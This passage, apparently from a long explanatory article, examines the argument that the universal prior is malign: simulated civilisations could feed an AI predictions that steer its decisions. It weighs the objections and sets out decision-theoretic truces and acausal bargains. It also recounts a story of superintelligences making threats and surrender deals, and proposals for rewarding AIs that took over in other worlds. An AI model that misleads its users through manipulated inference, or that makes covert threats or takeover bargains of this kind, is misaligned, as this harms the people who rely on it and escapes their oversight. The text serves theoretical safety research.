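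I think Christiano is right that not knowing the output rule isn't fatal to the argument, since the camera's builders don't know it either and the agents can spread their efforts. But a beacon that does better than a camera may still do worse than the direct search, and both men were guessing about that comparison. The argument fails if every channel the agents can control takes too many bits to specify for the selection advantage to make up the difference.

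### Having to specify the observer

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician working on AI alignment, told the podcaster Daniel Filan in *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that she thinks the manipulators' advantage comes from the form of the hypotheses. A reasoner that predicts its own camera must add a pointer, which Kosoy calls a bridge rule, to its theory of physics. This rule is long and looks arbitrary. Manipulators can write the same data into something easy to describe in terms of their basic physics, such as the spins of electrons. Kosoy supposes this might save a hundred bits, making the simulation 2^100 times as likely relative to the honest hypothesis. Like Wyeth, she thinks the manipulators' choice of target explains why the data come from a reasoner at all.

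She illustrates the underlying fault with a towel thrown over the camera, which turns every pixel black. A physicist would find it absurd to suppose that the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels are black, because nothing in fundamental physics singles out that camera. But for a reasoner whose hypotheses describe pixels, "all black" is a very simple condition, so this hypothesis takes only a few more bits to specify than ordinary physics.

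Kosoy's remedy, which she developed with Alexander Appel, is infra-Bayesian physicalism. Infra-Bayesianism replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result across the set. This lets a reasoner cope with a world too complicated for any of its hypotheses to describe fully. In the physicalist version, each hypothesis describes the world from outside, with no observer built in. The reasoner knows its own source code, looks for places in that world where the code is running, and should expect to observe the inputs the code receives there. It doesn't need a separate bridge rule for its camera, so manipulators can't gain by offering a shorter one.

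Kosoy also conjectures, but has not proved, that physicalist reasoners in the same world would come to agree. If so, an AI could not become convinced that it was in a simulation while its user, who had seen the same evidence from a different position, remained unconvinced. She allows that some ordinary reasoners might discover physicalism as one hypothesis among others, provided they have a computer that can run a short version of their own code.

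Kosoy hoped that removing bridge rules would make the problem manageable with confidence thresholds, where a system acts only if all hypotheses above some probability agree. In the comments under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Christiano replied that this method stops working once malign hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999 percent of the weight. The honest hypothesis must therefore come within about 30 bits of them, and he doubted that physicalism alone would bring it that close. Kosoy asked what would be left for a malign hypothesis to explain once bridge rules were gone and only the laws of physics remained. Christiano thought that the manipulators would still benefit from concentrating on influential reasoners, and that ruling them out would require choosing actions by their consequences and using induction only as a means to that.

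*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives a reason to side with Christiano. Even if a reasoner properly accounts for being a physical thing in the world, aliens could build many reasoners of the same kind and feed each one the target's data up to the decision, followed by whatever message suits the aliens. If they guessed the data well, most of the reasoners with those data would be theirs. Instead of using simulations, aliens with spare galaxies could build real planets, or "zoos", and use nanobots to alter the crucial events. A physicalist reasoner looking for its source code would seemingly find it running in the zoos as well. Kosoy's proposal removes the extra bits that come from a clumsy pointer, but aliens might make up for losing them by copying the target on a large enough scale.

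### Computing power

Although the universal prior ignores running time, manipulators need computing power because they have to reproduce the target's data. They have to guess any bit they can't compute, and each guess at a fair coin toss halves their weight. A lead of 40 bits would disappear after 40 such guesses. The honest program for a deterministic world never has to guess, because it runs the history. For this reason, Xu worries about targets whose use of the prior depends on precise historical details.

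The manipulators therefore need enough power to copy the relevant part of the target's history, which isn't quite the same as having more power than the target. They can have more power even if both worlds have the same physical laws, as in Dai's comparison, where one civilisation has colonised its universe. A civilisation with only as much power as its target might struggle to predict the target at all.

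A target that can only approximate the prior can't run an exact history of its own world, so it can't penalise a simulation for small departures from that history. Christiano made this point when he allowed that the exact prior, conditioned on real data, might be benign even though a reasoner who merely thinks about the prior is vulnerable. But the manipulators then have to work through a reasoner that may be too small to run them. Christiano remarked that a system which finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is using its resources very badly. Kosoy replied that the system doesn't need to run the manipulators, because it can work out in the abstract what they would do.

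Manipulation also uses the manipulators' own computing power, whether or not the prior penalises running time. Xu notes that they could use that power for things they value in their own world, and might decide that manipulation isn't worth it. However, the amount they need is fairly fixed, while the number of worlds they might influence is large.

### Something to gain and little to fear

If the manipulators had nothing to gain, they would have no reason to devote resources to manipulation, and the argument would fail. Xu speculates that some agents might imitate unimportant data because they like making good predictions, but it isn't clear that this would harm anyone. Wyeth suspects that caring about every mathematically possible world is a philosophical mistake. Few civilisations need to make that mistake, though, because rarity lowers the manipulators' weight by only a few bits, as in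 Dai's comparison. Christiano adds that a civilisation with only a slight interest could decide at random, proceeding with a probability of 1 percent, which would lower its message's weight by about 7 bits.

By the end of his exchange with Cohen, Christiano's main doubt was about this motive. The target only reasons about the universal prior, and nobody runs all its programs. A civilisation inside one of them has reason to act only if it thinks its choice is connected in the right way to what the target concludes. The manipulators lose weight if few agents reason like that, and Christiano accepted that the whole argument fails if none do. He saw a more ordinary motive where the target simulates the early history of some civilisations to see whether they commit to manipulation, because their behaviour would then affect the target causally.

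Cohen thought that manipulators might also be afraid to deceive the target. If they believed that someone was running their world only because its output kept matching real data, they would expect deception to get their world switched off. Christiano replied that nobody is running it, so nobody can switch it off.

The fear of being manipulated in return doesn't affect whether manipulation works. A civilisation that bases its own decisions on the universal prior can write to an output channel just as well as one that doesn't. Xu even considers chains of conquest, in which manipulators take over a world and use it to influence others, though such chains might add very little because each further world adds to the description length. So the manipulators' own safety from manipulation is the one advantage the argument doesn't need, as long as they don't treat their own choice as bearing on what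 other civilisations choose.

### Two worlds on equal terms

Suppose two worlds have equally short descriptions, and their civilisations have equal computing power and both rely on the universal prior for important decisions. Each civilisation can still ignore every stream in the other world that doesn't matter, and build a beacon that is easier to point to than the other's camera. These advantages come from deliberate imitation, so they remain even when the worlds are equal.

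Whether these advantages are large enough depends partly on the laws of physics. If the two worlds have different laws, the selection advantage must cover the whole description of the manipulators' world, as in the calculation above. If the laws are the same, they cancel, as in Dai's comparison, and the advantage only has to cover the starting conditions, the channel and the chance that a civilisation tries. Suppose the laws account for 60 bits and everything else for 30. A selection advantage of 40 bits is then 50 too few if the laws differ, but 10 more than needed if they are the same. Equal worlds are therefore more dangerous to each other when they share the same laws, provided they have enough power to predict one another.

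Neither side is safe any longer. Each could gain about as much in the other's world as it could lose in its own, and if both succeed, each has also spent resources on the simulations.

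## The symmetry argument under functional decision theory

Two civilisations that can manipulate each other on equal terms would both do better if neither tried. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* briefly explains why they might not try. Xu starts from the idea that humanity's reasoning is evidence about how agents in other universes reason. If humanity decides that the universal prior is malign and refuses to base decisions on it, agents elsewhere may decide the same. If no one uses the prior, no one has a reason to spend resources influencing it.

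In that outcome, everyone gives up the prior. The same starting point might instead lead to a truce, in which everyone keeps using the prior because no one manipulates it. A truce would be far more useful, but the argument for it needs stronger premises.

The disuse version of the argument has these steps:

1. Civilisations reason alike about whether to trust the universal prior.
2. Each concludes that the prior is malign and stops basing important decisions on it.
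3. Manipulation costs resources and pays only if some target uses the prior.
4. Therefore nobody manipulates.

The truce version has these:

1. Each civilisation can manipulate others, and others can manipulate it.
2. Each would lose more if everyone manipulated than it could gain by manipulating.
3. All of them decide by the same procedure, and all of them know this.
4. Each therefore chooses as if for everyone, and refrains.
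5. Everyone can then use the prior safely.

### Why disuse does not last

The conclusion of the disuse version removes the reason for giving up the prior. If nobody manipulates the prior, it is safe to use again, and a civilisation that avoids it gives up a good method of prediction for no benefit.

A small made-up game illustrates the problem. A user can rely on the prior, gaining b if the manipulator leaves it alone and losing d otherwise, or do without it and get 0. The manipulator loses k by writing false data and gains g if the user relies on the prior, where g is larger than k.

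| | Manipulator refrains | Manipulator writes false data |
|---|---|---|
| **User relies on the prior** | user b, manipulator 0 | user −d, manipulator g − k |
| **User does without it** | both 0 | user 0, manipulator −k |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the user relies on the prior and the manipulator refrains, the manipulator could gain by writing false data. Once it does, the user is better off not relying on the prior. The manipulator then loses k and gains nothing, so it stops, and the user has a reason to rely on the prior again.

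The two sides can be in equilibrium only if both choose at random. If the user relies on the prior with probability u, writing false data is worth ug − k on average to the manipulator, which is zero when u = k/g. If the manipulator writes false data with probability m, relying on the prior is worth (1 − m)b − md on average to the user, which is zero when m = b/(b + d). At these probabilities, neither side can gain by changing its strategy.

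Suppose that b is 1, d is 9, k is 1 and g is 100. The user then relies on the prior 1 percent of the time and the manipulator writes false data 10 percent of the time, so one decision in a thousand goes wrong. The user gains nothing from the prior on average, because the good outcomes offset the bad ones. Lowering k doesn't make manipulation more common. If k falls to 0.5, the manipulator still writes false data 10 percent of the time, and the user relies on the prior half as often.

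The fraction k/g can also stand for a share of civilisations. With the same numbers, manipulation is worthwhile as soon as more than one civilisation in a hundred relies on the prior. Xu accepts that the symmetry breaks if people in some universes don't realise that the prior is malign, or can't coordinate to avoid it. For instance, people in a universe with enormous computing power might start making decisions with a close approximation of the prior as soon as somebody discovered it. If manipulation takes few resources compared with what it gains, a few such universes are enough to make it worthwhile.

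The random solution assumes that neither side can foresee the other's choice, but manipulators have to simulate their targets. Suppose they foresee the user's choice perfectly and write false data exactly when the user relies on the prior. A user who treats the manipulators' decision as fixed can't settle on a choice. If it expects to avoid the prior, it expects no manipulation and so wants to use the prior, but once it expects to use the prior, it expects false data and wants to avoid it.

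Yudkowsky and Soares discuss Death in Damascus, a well-known problem with this structure. Death tells a man in Damascus, "I am coming for you tomorrow," and has correctly predicted which city the man will be in. A causal reasoner wants to flee to Aleppo if he expects to stay, and wants to stay if he expects to flee. A functional reasoner accepts that Death will be wherever he goes, so he stays and saves the cost of the journey.

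Similarly, a user who follows functional decision theory and faces manipulators with perfect foresight would lose d by using the prior and nothing by avoiding it, so they give it up. Avoiding the prior is now stable, but only because manipulators are ready to exploit anyone who goes back to it. It keeps the user safe whatever anyone else does, but the prior is still unusable.

### A truce between identical worlds

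For a truce, the same civilisations have to be both manipulators and targets. Take two identical worlds that both rely on the prior. Suppose that successful manipulation takes something worth 3 from the target and that it is worth the same to the manipulator, who spends 2 on simulations. Unlike in the previous game, let g now be the gain after costs, which is 1. The loss L that the other world's manipulation inflicts is 3. One world's payoffs, again invented for illustration, are then:

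| | Other world refrains | Other world manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| **This world refrains** | 0 | −3 |
| **This world manipulates** | 1 | −2 |

A causal reasoner takes the other world's choice as given and gains 1 by manipulating, whatever that choice is. Both worlds contain the same reasoner, so both manipulate, and each ends up with g − L, or −2. A functional reasoner considers only the cases where both worlds make the same choice. Refraining is then worth 0 and manipulating is worth −2, so both worlds refrain.

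In general, functional reasoners in this position refrain when L is larger than g. If the manipulator values what it takes as much as the target did, L exceeds g by the value of the resources used for the simulations, so the condition always holds between equal worlds. It can fail if manipulators value what they take more than its owners do. If what they took were worth 6 to them, g would be 4 and universal manipulation would leave each world 1 better off, so functional reasoners would all manipulate.

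Civilisations also have to decide whether to use the prior at all. Suppose using it adds 1 to each world's payoff, and a world without it gets 0. A truce is then worth 1 to each world, general disuse 0, and universal manipulation −1. So if civilisations' choices are linked closely enough for them all to give up the prior together, they would do better to keep using it and refrain from manipulation. For functional reasoners, the disuse that Xu describes is a fallback for when they can't count on a truce.

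### From the same procedure to the same choice

The truce depends on the step from "we decide in the same way" to "I should choose as if for all of us". In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) defends this step with an example much like the two calculators, in which schoolchildren at opposite ends of the United States both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. If reasoning alone determines what to do in a symmetric dilemma, everyone who reasons correctly will reach the same answer. Each person then only has to work out which shared answer is better for them.

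It doesn't matter if the others have already chosen. Someone who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 changes her mind about what was in other people's sealed envelopes all along, without thinking that their contents have just changed. This matters here because separate programs in the universal prior have no common clock, so there is no fact about which world decides first.

Yudkowsky and Soares turn the idea into a formula. Let V be the value of the outcome, x the agent's observations, P her beliefs, and G a graph of what depends on what. A causal reasoner picks the act a with the highest value of

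E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x),

where "do" means setting one variable by hand and changing only what lies downstream of it in the graph. A functional reasoner picks the a with the highest value of

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

In the graph of the game between two worlds, arrows lead from FDT(P, G, x), the output of the decision procedure, to both worlds' acts, and no arrow connects the two acts directly.

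The symmetry argument doesn't require the worlds to have a common origin. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two species could independently arrive at the same decision theory, just as humans and aliens might each discover arithmetic.

Hofstadter's own test was discouraging. He asked twenty friends to choose once between cooperating and defecting, and matched each choice against the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators earned 3 dollars each, two defectors earned 1 dollar each, and a defector matched with a cooperator earned 5 dollars while the cooperator earned nothing. Each person would have earned 57 dollars if everyone had cooperated and 19 if everyone had defected. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors earned 43 dollars each and the cooperators 15. Some of the cooperators had reasons unrelated to Hofstadter's argument. One tossed a coin, and another didn't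 want a magazine to record him as a defector.

One player, Scott Buresh, assumed that everybody went through the same mental process as he did. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he concluded that about a third of the others would cooperate, worked out his best reply to that, and defected. A would-be manipulator could likewise treat its own inclination to refrain as evidence that others will refrain, and then take advantage of them. Hofstadter answers that this last step is also part of the shared reasoning, so the others will take it too.

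Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* applies Hofstadter's idea to agents in distant parts of a very large universe. In a simplified version of the game, each of twenty players can either give every other player 2 dollars or keep 5. Each earns 38 dollars if everyone gives and 5 if nobody does. Oesterheld distinguishes between telling the players that they are all rational and telling them that they think alike about strange problems like this one.

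The distinction between shared rationality and similar thinking matters for a truce. Shared rationality guarantees a shared choice only if there is a single rational answer, and Hofstadter's friends couldn't agree on one. Civilisations that think alike can make the same choice without a single rational answer, but they would need some reason to believe that they think alike.

Oesterheld adds that people normally have other evidence about how those around them will act, which makes the evidence from their own choices less important. Civilisations in separate worlds have little of this other evidence, though a manipulator gets some when it simulates its target.

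### The dispute over functional decision theory

The obvious objection to refraining is that manipulation earns 1 more whatever the other world does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this comparison changes one world's choice while holding the other's fixed. When both worlds run the same procedure, they think this is like imagining that a working calculator gives the wrong sum. If the comparison instead assumes that both worlds choose alike, refraining does better. They conclude that each decision theory has its own test for whether one option beats another in every case, so such a test can't decide between theories. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), which sets out functional decision theory in a philosophy journal, presents its own case in which the best act is worse by the causal reasoner's comparison.

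In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz denies that causal reasoners imagine anything impossible. When they consider a different act, they imagine a world in which their own decision procedure gives a different answer. If so, the disagreement is about whether the copy's answer must also change.

Schwarz also thinks that it is functional reasoners who must suppose something impossible. Mathematicians who suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime number, will accept anything that follows from it, including contradictions. If functional reasoners did this, supposing that their procedure gave another output would imply every outcome at once. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a technical difficulty. Mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. A functional reasoner also needs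 to know only how a few other choices would differ.

Schwarz suggests that an agent should instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice, which involves nothing impossible. This would probably be enough for exact copies, since they are all the same kind of agent.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) argues that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means "negative" in that country too, the two calculators compute different things. If it means "positive" there, they compute the same thing in different notation. MacAskill sees no deeper fact that could settle whether they run the same algorithm.

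One might answer that anyone who knows the rule for translating between the calculators can work out either display from the other. But with a complicated enough rule, almost any process can count as running almost any algorithm, and MacAskill worries that someone following functional decision theory would have to treat part of the American economy as a copy of herself. This objection matters little for a truce between identical worlds, where nothing needs translating, but it matters more when the agents have different bodies, languages and physics.

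MacAskill also objects that the theory draws a sharp line where there should be none. He considers a simple physical cause of someone's behaviour that gradually becomes more like an agent predicting it, and argues that at some point a tiny change would reverse the theory's advice. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an imperfect model weakens the dependence between two choices without removing it, which suggests that dependence comes in degrees. But they have no general method for measuring it, and a truce between civilisations that are only partly alike would need one.

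His most striking objection is a case he calls Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and taking the empty right one costs 100 dollars. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted you would take the right box. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. According to MacAskill, functional decision theory recommends taking the left box, even though you can see the bomb. This breaks the principle, which he thinks any decision theory should respect, that someone who is certain of each option's outcome should take the best option.

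In a comment on the post, Abram Demski replies with the updateless standard, which judges a policy as someone who has not yet seen the boxes would. Always taking the right box costs 100 dollars each time, while always taking the left box means burning once in 10²⁴ cases. Taking the left box is therefore better on average unless burning is at least as bad as losing 10²⁶ dollars.

A truce can lead to a milder version of the same conflict. Suppose a civilisation becomes certain that nobody will manipulate it. Manipulating is then certain to be worth 1 and refraining 0, so under MacAskill's principle it should manipulate. Under Demski's standard, it should refrain if everyone in its position would make the same choice. The truce therefore holds only if civilisations keep to their policy even when they know they would gain by breaking it.

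MacAskill prefers to judge acts and characters separately. Defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma can be the right act even if it is better to be a cooperator, for example because others can see your character and treat you accordingly. This gives causal reasoners a reason to become cooperators on Earth, but no reason to become civilisations that refrain from manipulation through the universal prior, because changing their own character has no effects in another world.

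The same problem arises if causal reasoners rewrite their own decision procedures. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such reasoners would abandon causal decision theory for future dilemmas but keep it for those already under way. A copy in another world is not a causal result of the rewriting, so a causal reasoner has no reason to make its new procedure take that copy into account.

Schwarz points out that causal reasoners will cooperate if they care enough about each other. In the game between two worlds, a manipulator that gave the target's loss a weight of more than one third would refrain without any acausal reasoning, because the harm of 3 would then outweigh the gain of 1. But concern for other worlds could also motivate manipulation, since a civilisation that cares about them may want to reshape them according to its own values.

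A truce requires potential manipulators to follow functional decision theory, or something close to it, whether or not it is the correct account of rationality. The dispute over its correctness still matters, because Xu's argument treats human reasoning as evidence about reasoning elsewhere. MacAskill reports that many people in the online rationalist community take functional decision theory very seriously, while academic decision theorists do not. If human disagreement is a guide, other civilisations will disagree about it too, and some potential manipulators will be causal reasoners.

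### What the truce needs

First, the loss L has to threaten the same civilisation that could gain g. A civilisation that can manipulate others but has nothing to lose itself is better off under universal manipulation, so the calculation above gives it no reason to refrain, though it might have one if it chose its policy before knowing its position. Having copies also doesn't help when a game rewards acting differently from them. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a functional reasoner always loses a game that punishes her for making the same choice as a copy of herself, though they consider such games unfair.

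They also need to share a procedure, which takes more than following the same theory. In the formula, the procedure's output depends on the agent's beliefs P, her graph G and her observations x. If two functional reasoners have different beliefs, their outputs may still be related, but their shared theory doesn't show how. Inhabitants of identical worlds avoid this difficulty because they have the same beliefs and observations, but less similar civilisations would have to estimate how closely their choices are connected.

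Finally, the civilisations need mutual knowledge. Two functional reasoners might be exact copies and still manipulate each other if neither knows about the other, because their graphs would then contain no arrow from the procedure to the other world's act. Hofstadter requires each player to be rational, to rely on the others to be rational, to rely on them to rely on everyone else, and so on. He thinks players can reach this mutual reliance in one step, by seeing that they are all in the same position. Civilisations in different worlds would have to see this without any message to confirm it.

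Another of Hofstadter's examples, from the mathematician Robert Wolf, shows how easily doubt can spread. Twenty people sit alone, each facing a button. Anyone who pushes gets 100 dollars. If nobody pushes, everyone gets 1,000 dollars, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. A player who feels slightly tempted to push realises that the others probably do too, which makes pushing look safer, and the others can work this out as well. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt" and thinks that clever players may be more prone to it than slow ones.

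Relying on the universal prior during a truce carries a similar risk, since a single heavily weighted manipulator could corrupt it for everyone. With the earlier payoffs of b = 1 and d = 9, a user should rely on the prior only if the chance of manipulation is below 10 percent. If there are nineteen potential manipulators and each decides independently, each has to be about 99.5 percent likely to refrain. A civilisation that is less confident than that in the others' restraint should avoid the prior even if it doesn't intend to manipulate anyone.

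## Policies chosen before knowing which world one is in

Agents in two identical worlds have a reason not to manipulate each other, because each could also be a victim. But some manipulators can tell that they are safe. The agents in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* learn how simple their own physics is, and can infer that a world with a very long description has too little weight in the universal prior for its inhabitants to manipulate them in return.

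Updateless decision theory might still give the manipulators a reason to refrain. An updateless agent judges its policy by the prior, under which it could be in either the simple world or the complex one.

### Dai's rule

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai's agent responds to its input with the output Y that has the highest value of

Σ P_Y(E) × U(E).

As before, U(E) is the value of E, one way in which all the programs might run. P_Y(E) is the probability of E if the agent's output is Y. This 2009 rule picks an output only for the input that arrived. Dai revised it the following year because outputs chosen separately for each input can be poorly coordinated. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example. An agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between 10 and 20 dollars, but gets nothing if it would have chosen differently after the opposite result. If the agent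 expects that it would have taken 10 dollars after the opposite result, it will take 10 now as well. Under the revised rule, which McAllister writes out, the agent compares whole policies f instead of single outputs, so it always takes the 20 dollars.

The revision matters here because a manipulator and its target observe different things. A truce is a policy under which an agent refrains from manipulation if it finds itself in a simple world and relies on the prior if it finds itself in a complex one. Relying on the prior is a good idea only if agents in simple worlds refrain, so an agent has to judge both parts of the policy together.

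Dai's own example is counterfactual mugging. An agent has 100 dollars, and a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the 100 dollars. On tails, it pays the agent 10,000 dollars if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent with a policy of paying ends up with either nothing or 10,100 dollars, an average of 5,050, while one that refuses has 100 either way. The updateless agent therefore pays even after it has seen heads. A civilisation in a simple world that refrains from manipulation would similarly give up a certain gain because it might have been a target. The odds differ, however, because Dai's coin is fair while the prior strongly favours simple worlds.

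### A million to one

Suppose a simple world has 2²⁰ (about a million) times the weight of a complex one. Agents in the simple world can manipulate those in the complex one, who cannot retaliate. Two made-up calculations show that whether an updateless agent would refrain from manipulation depends on what the weights mean.

First take the weights as the odds of occupying each role. Manipulation brings the civilisation in the simple world a gain of g, after costs, and inflicts a loss of L on the other. Someone who will belong to one of the two, and will care only about her own, has about a million chances of the gain for each chance of the loss. Compared with refraining, a policy of manipulation changes her expected value by

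(2²⁰ × g − L) / (2²⁰ + 1).

Refraining is the better policy only if L is more than about a million times g. With the earlier payoffs of g = 1 and L = 3, manipulation is worth 0.999996 on average, so being updateless makes almost no difference. Because g and L are utilities, losing everything could count for far more than gaining as much again, but it would have to count for about a million times more to make refraining better.

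Now suppose that the weights say how much each world matters. Nothing passes between the worlds, so whatever the manipulators gain, they gain in the target's world. They might get a planet there reshaped to their taste. Let G be the value of that change before costs. G and L then both carry the weight of the complex world, which is 1, and their sum is

G − L.

The weight of the simple world has cancelled out. If the loss is at least as large as the gain, manipulation produces no net value and wastes the resources used for it. The simulations run in the world that matters most, so the waste is very large. If they use resources worth k there, the full change is G − L − 2²⁰ × k. In the earlier game G and L were both 3 and k was 2, so the change is about minus two million. Even a manipulator that ignored the target's loss would need G to be about a million times k. It might still manage this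 if the simulations needed few resources or worked on a great many targets.

The two results differ because the calculations attach the gain to different worlds. If the weights are odds, they apply to the simple world, where the people who want the planet reshaped live. If the weights measure importance, they apply to the world that contains the planet. The distinction wouldn't matter for an ordinary theft, because a thief takes the goods home, but these manipulators never see the planet they have taken.

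The calculation with odds assumes someone who could have ended up in either world and whose values would have depended on which one. The calculation with importance assumes a single set of values that covers both worlds and counts the target's loss as a loss.

Dai discussed both ways of reading the weights in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, a December 2009 essay that lists four possibilities. In the first, only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which. In the other three, all worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one we are in, measure how real each world is, or measure how much we care about each. Dai leans towards the last, because every version of the universal prior depends on an arbitrary choice of machine, and people are allowed to have arbitrary values. A commenter asked why, in that case, we shouldn't care only about worlds where everything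 turns out well. The answer in the thread was that someone who became convinced that all possible worlds are real probably wouldn't put all their money into lottery tickets, and so must already care more about simple worlds.

Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, encounters the same ambiguity when he tries to define a probability by the odds at which someone would bet, with a happy planet appearing somewhere far away as the prize. This definition works for hyperinflation but fails for the question of whether one is in a simulation, because the bet doesn't specify whether the planet appears inside the simulation or outside it. Matolcsi concludes that for such questions one should drop probabilities and ask what is at stake in the decision. In the case of manipulators, that means asking by whose values the reshaped planet is a gain, and in which world.

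Caring fits Dai's rule more naturally, since U depends on how programs run, and a reshaped planet is part of how the target's program runs. But restraint is then the better choice only if L lowers the manipulators' own U, and agents who cared about the target's losses in that way would have had little reason to manipulate it.

### Different values need a bargain

Real manipulators would presumably have different goals from their targets. The utility function of the civilisation in the simple world would then contain G and k, while that of the civilisation in the complex world would contain L. Both could follow Dai's rule perfectly and still maximise different sums. For the manipulators, refraining is better only if G is less than k, or if the target does something for them in return.

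A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* raised a similar difficulty in 2009. Two people each design an AI, and the AIs play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma without seeing each other's source code. If the designers would defect in such a game themselves, they will want their AIs to defect, even if that means writing an exception into an updateless decision procedure.

To agree on a policy, the two civilisations would need some way of combining their values. They might maximise a × U₁ + b × U₂, where U₁ is the manipulators' utility function, U₂ is the target's, and a and b are bargaining weights. If g is the manipulators' gain after costs and L is the target's loss, the combined policy is to manipulate whenever a × g is greater than b × L. If a is 2²⁰ times b, because the manipulators' world has that much more prior weight, the policy is again to manipulate unless L is at least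 about a million times g. If a and b are equal, the policy is not to manipulate whenever L exceeds g. The dispute about what the prior weights mean is now a dispute about bargaining power, and Dai's rule doesn't determine a or b. The units of utility are also arbitrary. Multiplying U₁ by a thousand changes none of the manipulators' own choices, but it changes the combined policy.

The target could also offer the manipulators resources if they leave its predictions alone. Suppose g is 1, L is 3, and the target devotes resources worth 2 to whatever the manipulators value. The manipulators gain 2 instead of the 1 they would get from manipulation, and the target loses 2 instead of 3. Both are better off because nobody spends resources on simulations. This is closer to tribute than to a truce, though, and it is difficult for the target, which has to work out who its likely manipulators are and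 what they want. The manipulators' task is easier, since they need to predict the target anyway.

### The Demiurge's older brother

Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, written around 2012, applies this kind of reasoning to a very unequal case. A newly built superintelligence, 9-tsiak, wakes up more than two billion years ago. The universe is by then 12.8 billion years old, so 9-tsiak concludes that it is almost certainly not the first of its kind and that an older rival will destroy it. It simulates the oldest superintelligence to negotiate a surrender.

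The simulated Older Brother is frightened too. Only one superintelligence can be the oldest, so when it woke up, it also assumed that it wasn't. It describes two star systems a thousand light years apart, each of which may have produced a superintelligence that the other can't yet see. Both benefit from a policy that whichever proves stronger will protect the weaker one's values. They might also perform a "values handshake", in which each adopts an average of the two sets of values. Each would then be nearly certain that its values will partly survive, instead of facing an even chance of annihilation.

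So far the bargain is between agents who exist and might meet. Older Brother then also demands that, if it never comes to exist, 9-tsiak spare the biological civilisation that would have built it. 9-tsiak replies that "nonexistent beings hold no leverage". Older Brother threatens that, if it does exist, it will destroy any superintelligence that hasn't adopted the policy of sparing the makers of rivals that never came to exist.

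9-tsiak points out that Older Brother would have no reason to carry out the threat, since its own existence would be secure by then. Older Brother replies by citing Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem in which a driver rescues a traveller from the desert only if he foresees that the traveller will pay once they reach town. The traveller's policy on paying determines whether he is rescued, and Older Brother acts as if its own policy could likewise determine whether it ever comes to exist. 9-tsiak gives in and promises to hide its engineering works from young civilisations too. In an epilogue set in 2114, this explains why humans have never seen any aliens.

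Updateless agents can justify such threats. LessWrong's article on the theory argues that it is rational to be someone who carries out threats even when doing so harms them, if people rarely provoke them, because the harm then seldom occurs. The story is a demanding test case for a truce in the universal prior because even the strongest party agrees to restraint, including towards beings who can do nothing for it. But two features of the story help to bring this about. The oldest superintelligence doesn't know that it is the oldest, whereas a civilisation can discover that its physics is simple. Older Brother might also arrive with an army, whereas a complex world can't reach a simple one at all.

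Readers of the story found further gaps. One noted that the handshake appeals only to agents with diminishing returns. An agent that values each extra paperclip as much as the last would prefer a 50.001 percent chance of a whole universe of them to the certainty of half a universe. Another reader argued that any agent considering the bargain already exists, so it can ignore cases in which it doesn't. On this view, the agent should make peace with the rivals it meets and conquer younger civilisations before they can build new rivals.

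### Insurance sold too late

*Acausal trade* (Armstrong, 2017) extends the second reader's complaint to a general criticism of agreements that agents supposedly make before they exist. Armstrong accepts the usual argument that a causal reasoner who expects to face predictors should rewrite itself, because it will profit from doing so. Likewise, an agent that thinks about counterfactual mugging in advance should become one that pays. But if it first hears of the problem after losing the toss, it is lucky to have heard so late, and it would give up that advantage by paying.

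Armstrong replaces the coin with the statement that 17 × 19 = 323. The agent may briefly not know whether this is true and could commit itself to paying before it finds out, but checking the multiplication is obviously better. He then imagines being told there was an even chance he would have been born with radically different and stupid values. He sees no benefit in serving those values now. He argues that "never-existence insurance always arrives too late", because an agent can't rewrite itself before it exists and the deal is a pure loss from its first moment onwards.

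Armstrong allows that the deal can be worth making if the agent may be a simulation run before its real counterpart exists, or if a large network of agents enforces the deal. It can also be worth making if other possible worlds are real and the agent cares about what happens in them, though he regards this as ordinary acausal trade.

Manipulators fall at least partly under the last exception, since they wouldn't bother to manipulate other worlds if they didn't care about them. Armstrong's criticism therefore counts against a civilisation refraining because it might have been a target (the reasoning behind the calculation with odds), but not against one refraining because the target will give it something it wants. The second reason doesn't require a civilisation to be updateless about its own existence, but the target must still have something to offer.

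In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) suggested that if humans keep control of AI, they should reward AIs that have taken over in other worlds for sparing the humans there. Commenters extended this to an insurance pool that includes alien civilisations, in which the survivors provide the rewards on behalf of the rest, and there was a long argument about whether lucky civilisations would join.

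Nate Soares doubted that competent civilisations would join an insurance deal once they could see how competent they were. He argued that nobody would share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a huge throat tumour. The smoker may plead that everyone would have wanted to join before they knew who was ill, but the others can answer that they don't smoke. Ryan Greenblatt replied that this was like refusing to pay after losing the toss in counterfactual mugging. He imagined planets that each put their risk at 50 percent, but could learn by thinking harder whether it was almost 100 percent or almost zero. All of them would prefer to make the deal before thinking harder, and he added that the smoker could likewise have joined at the age of ten.

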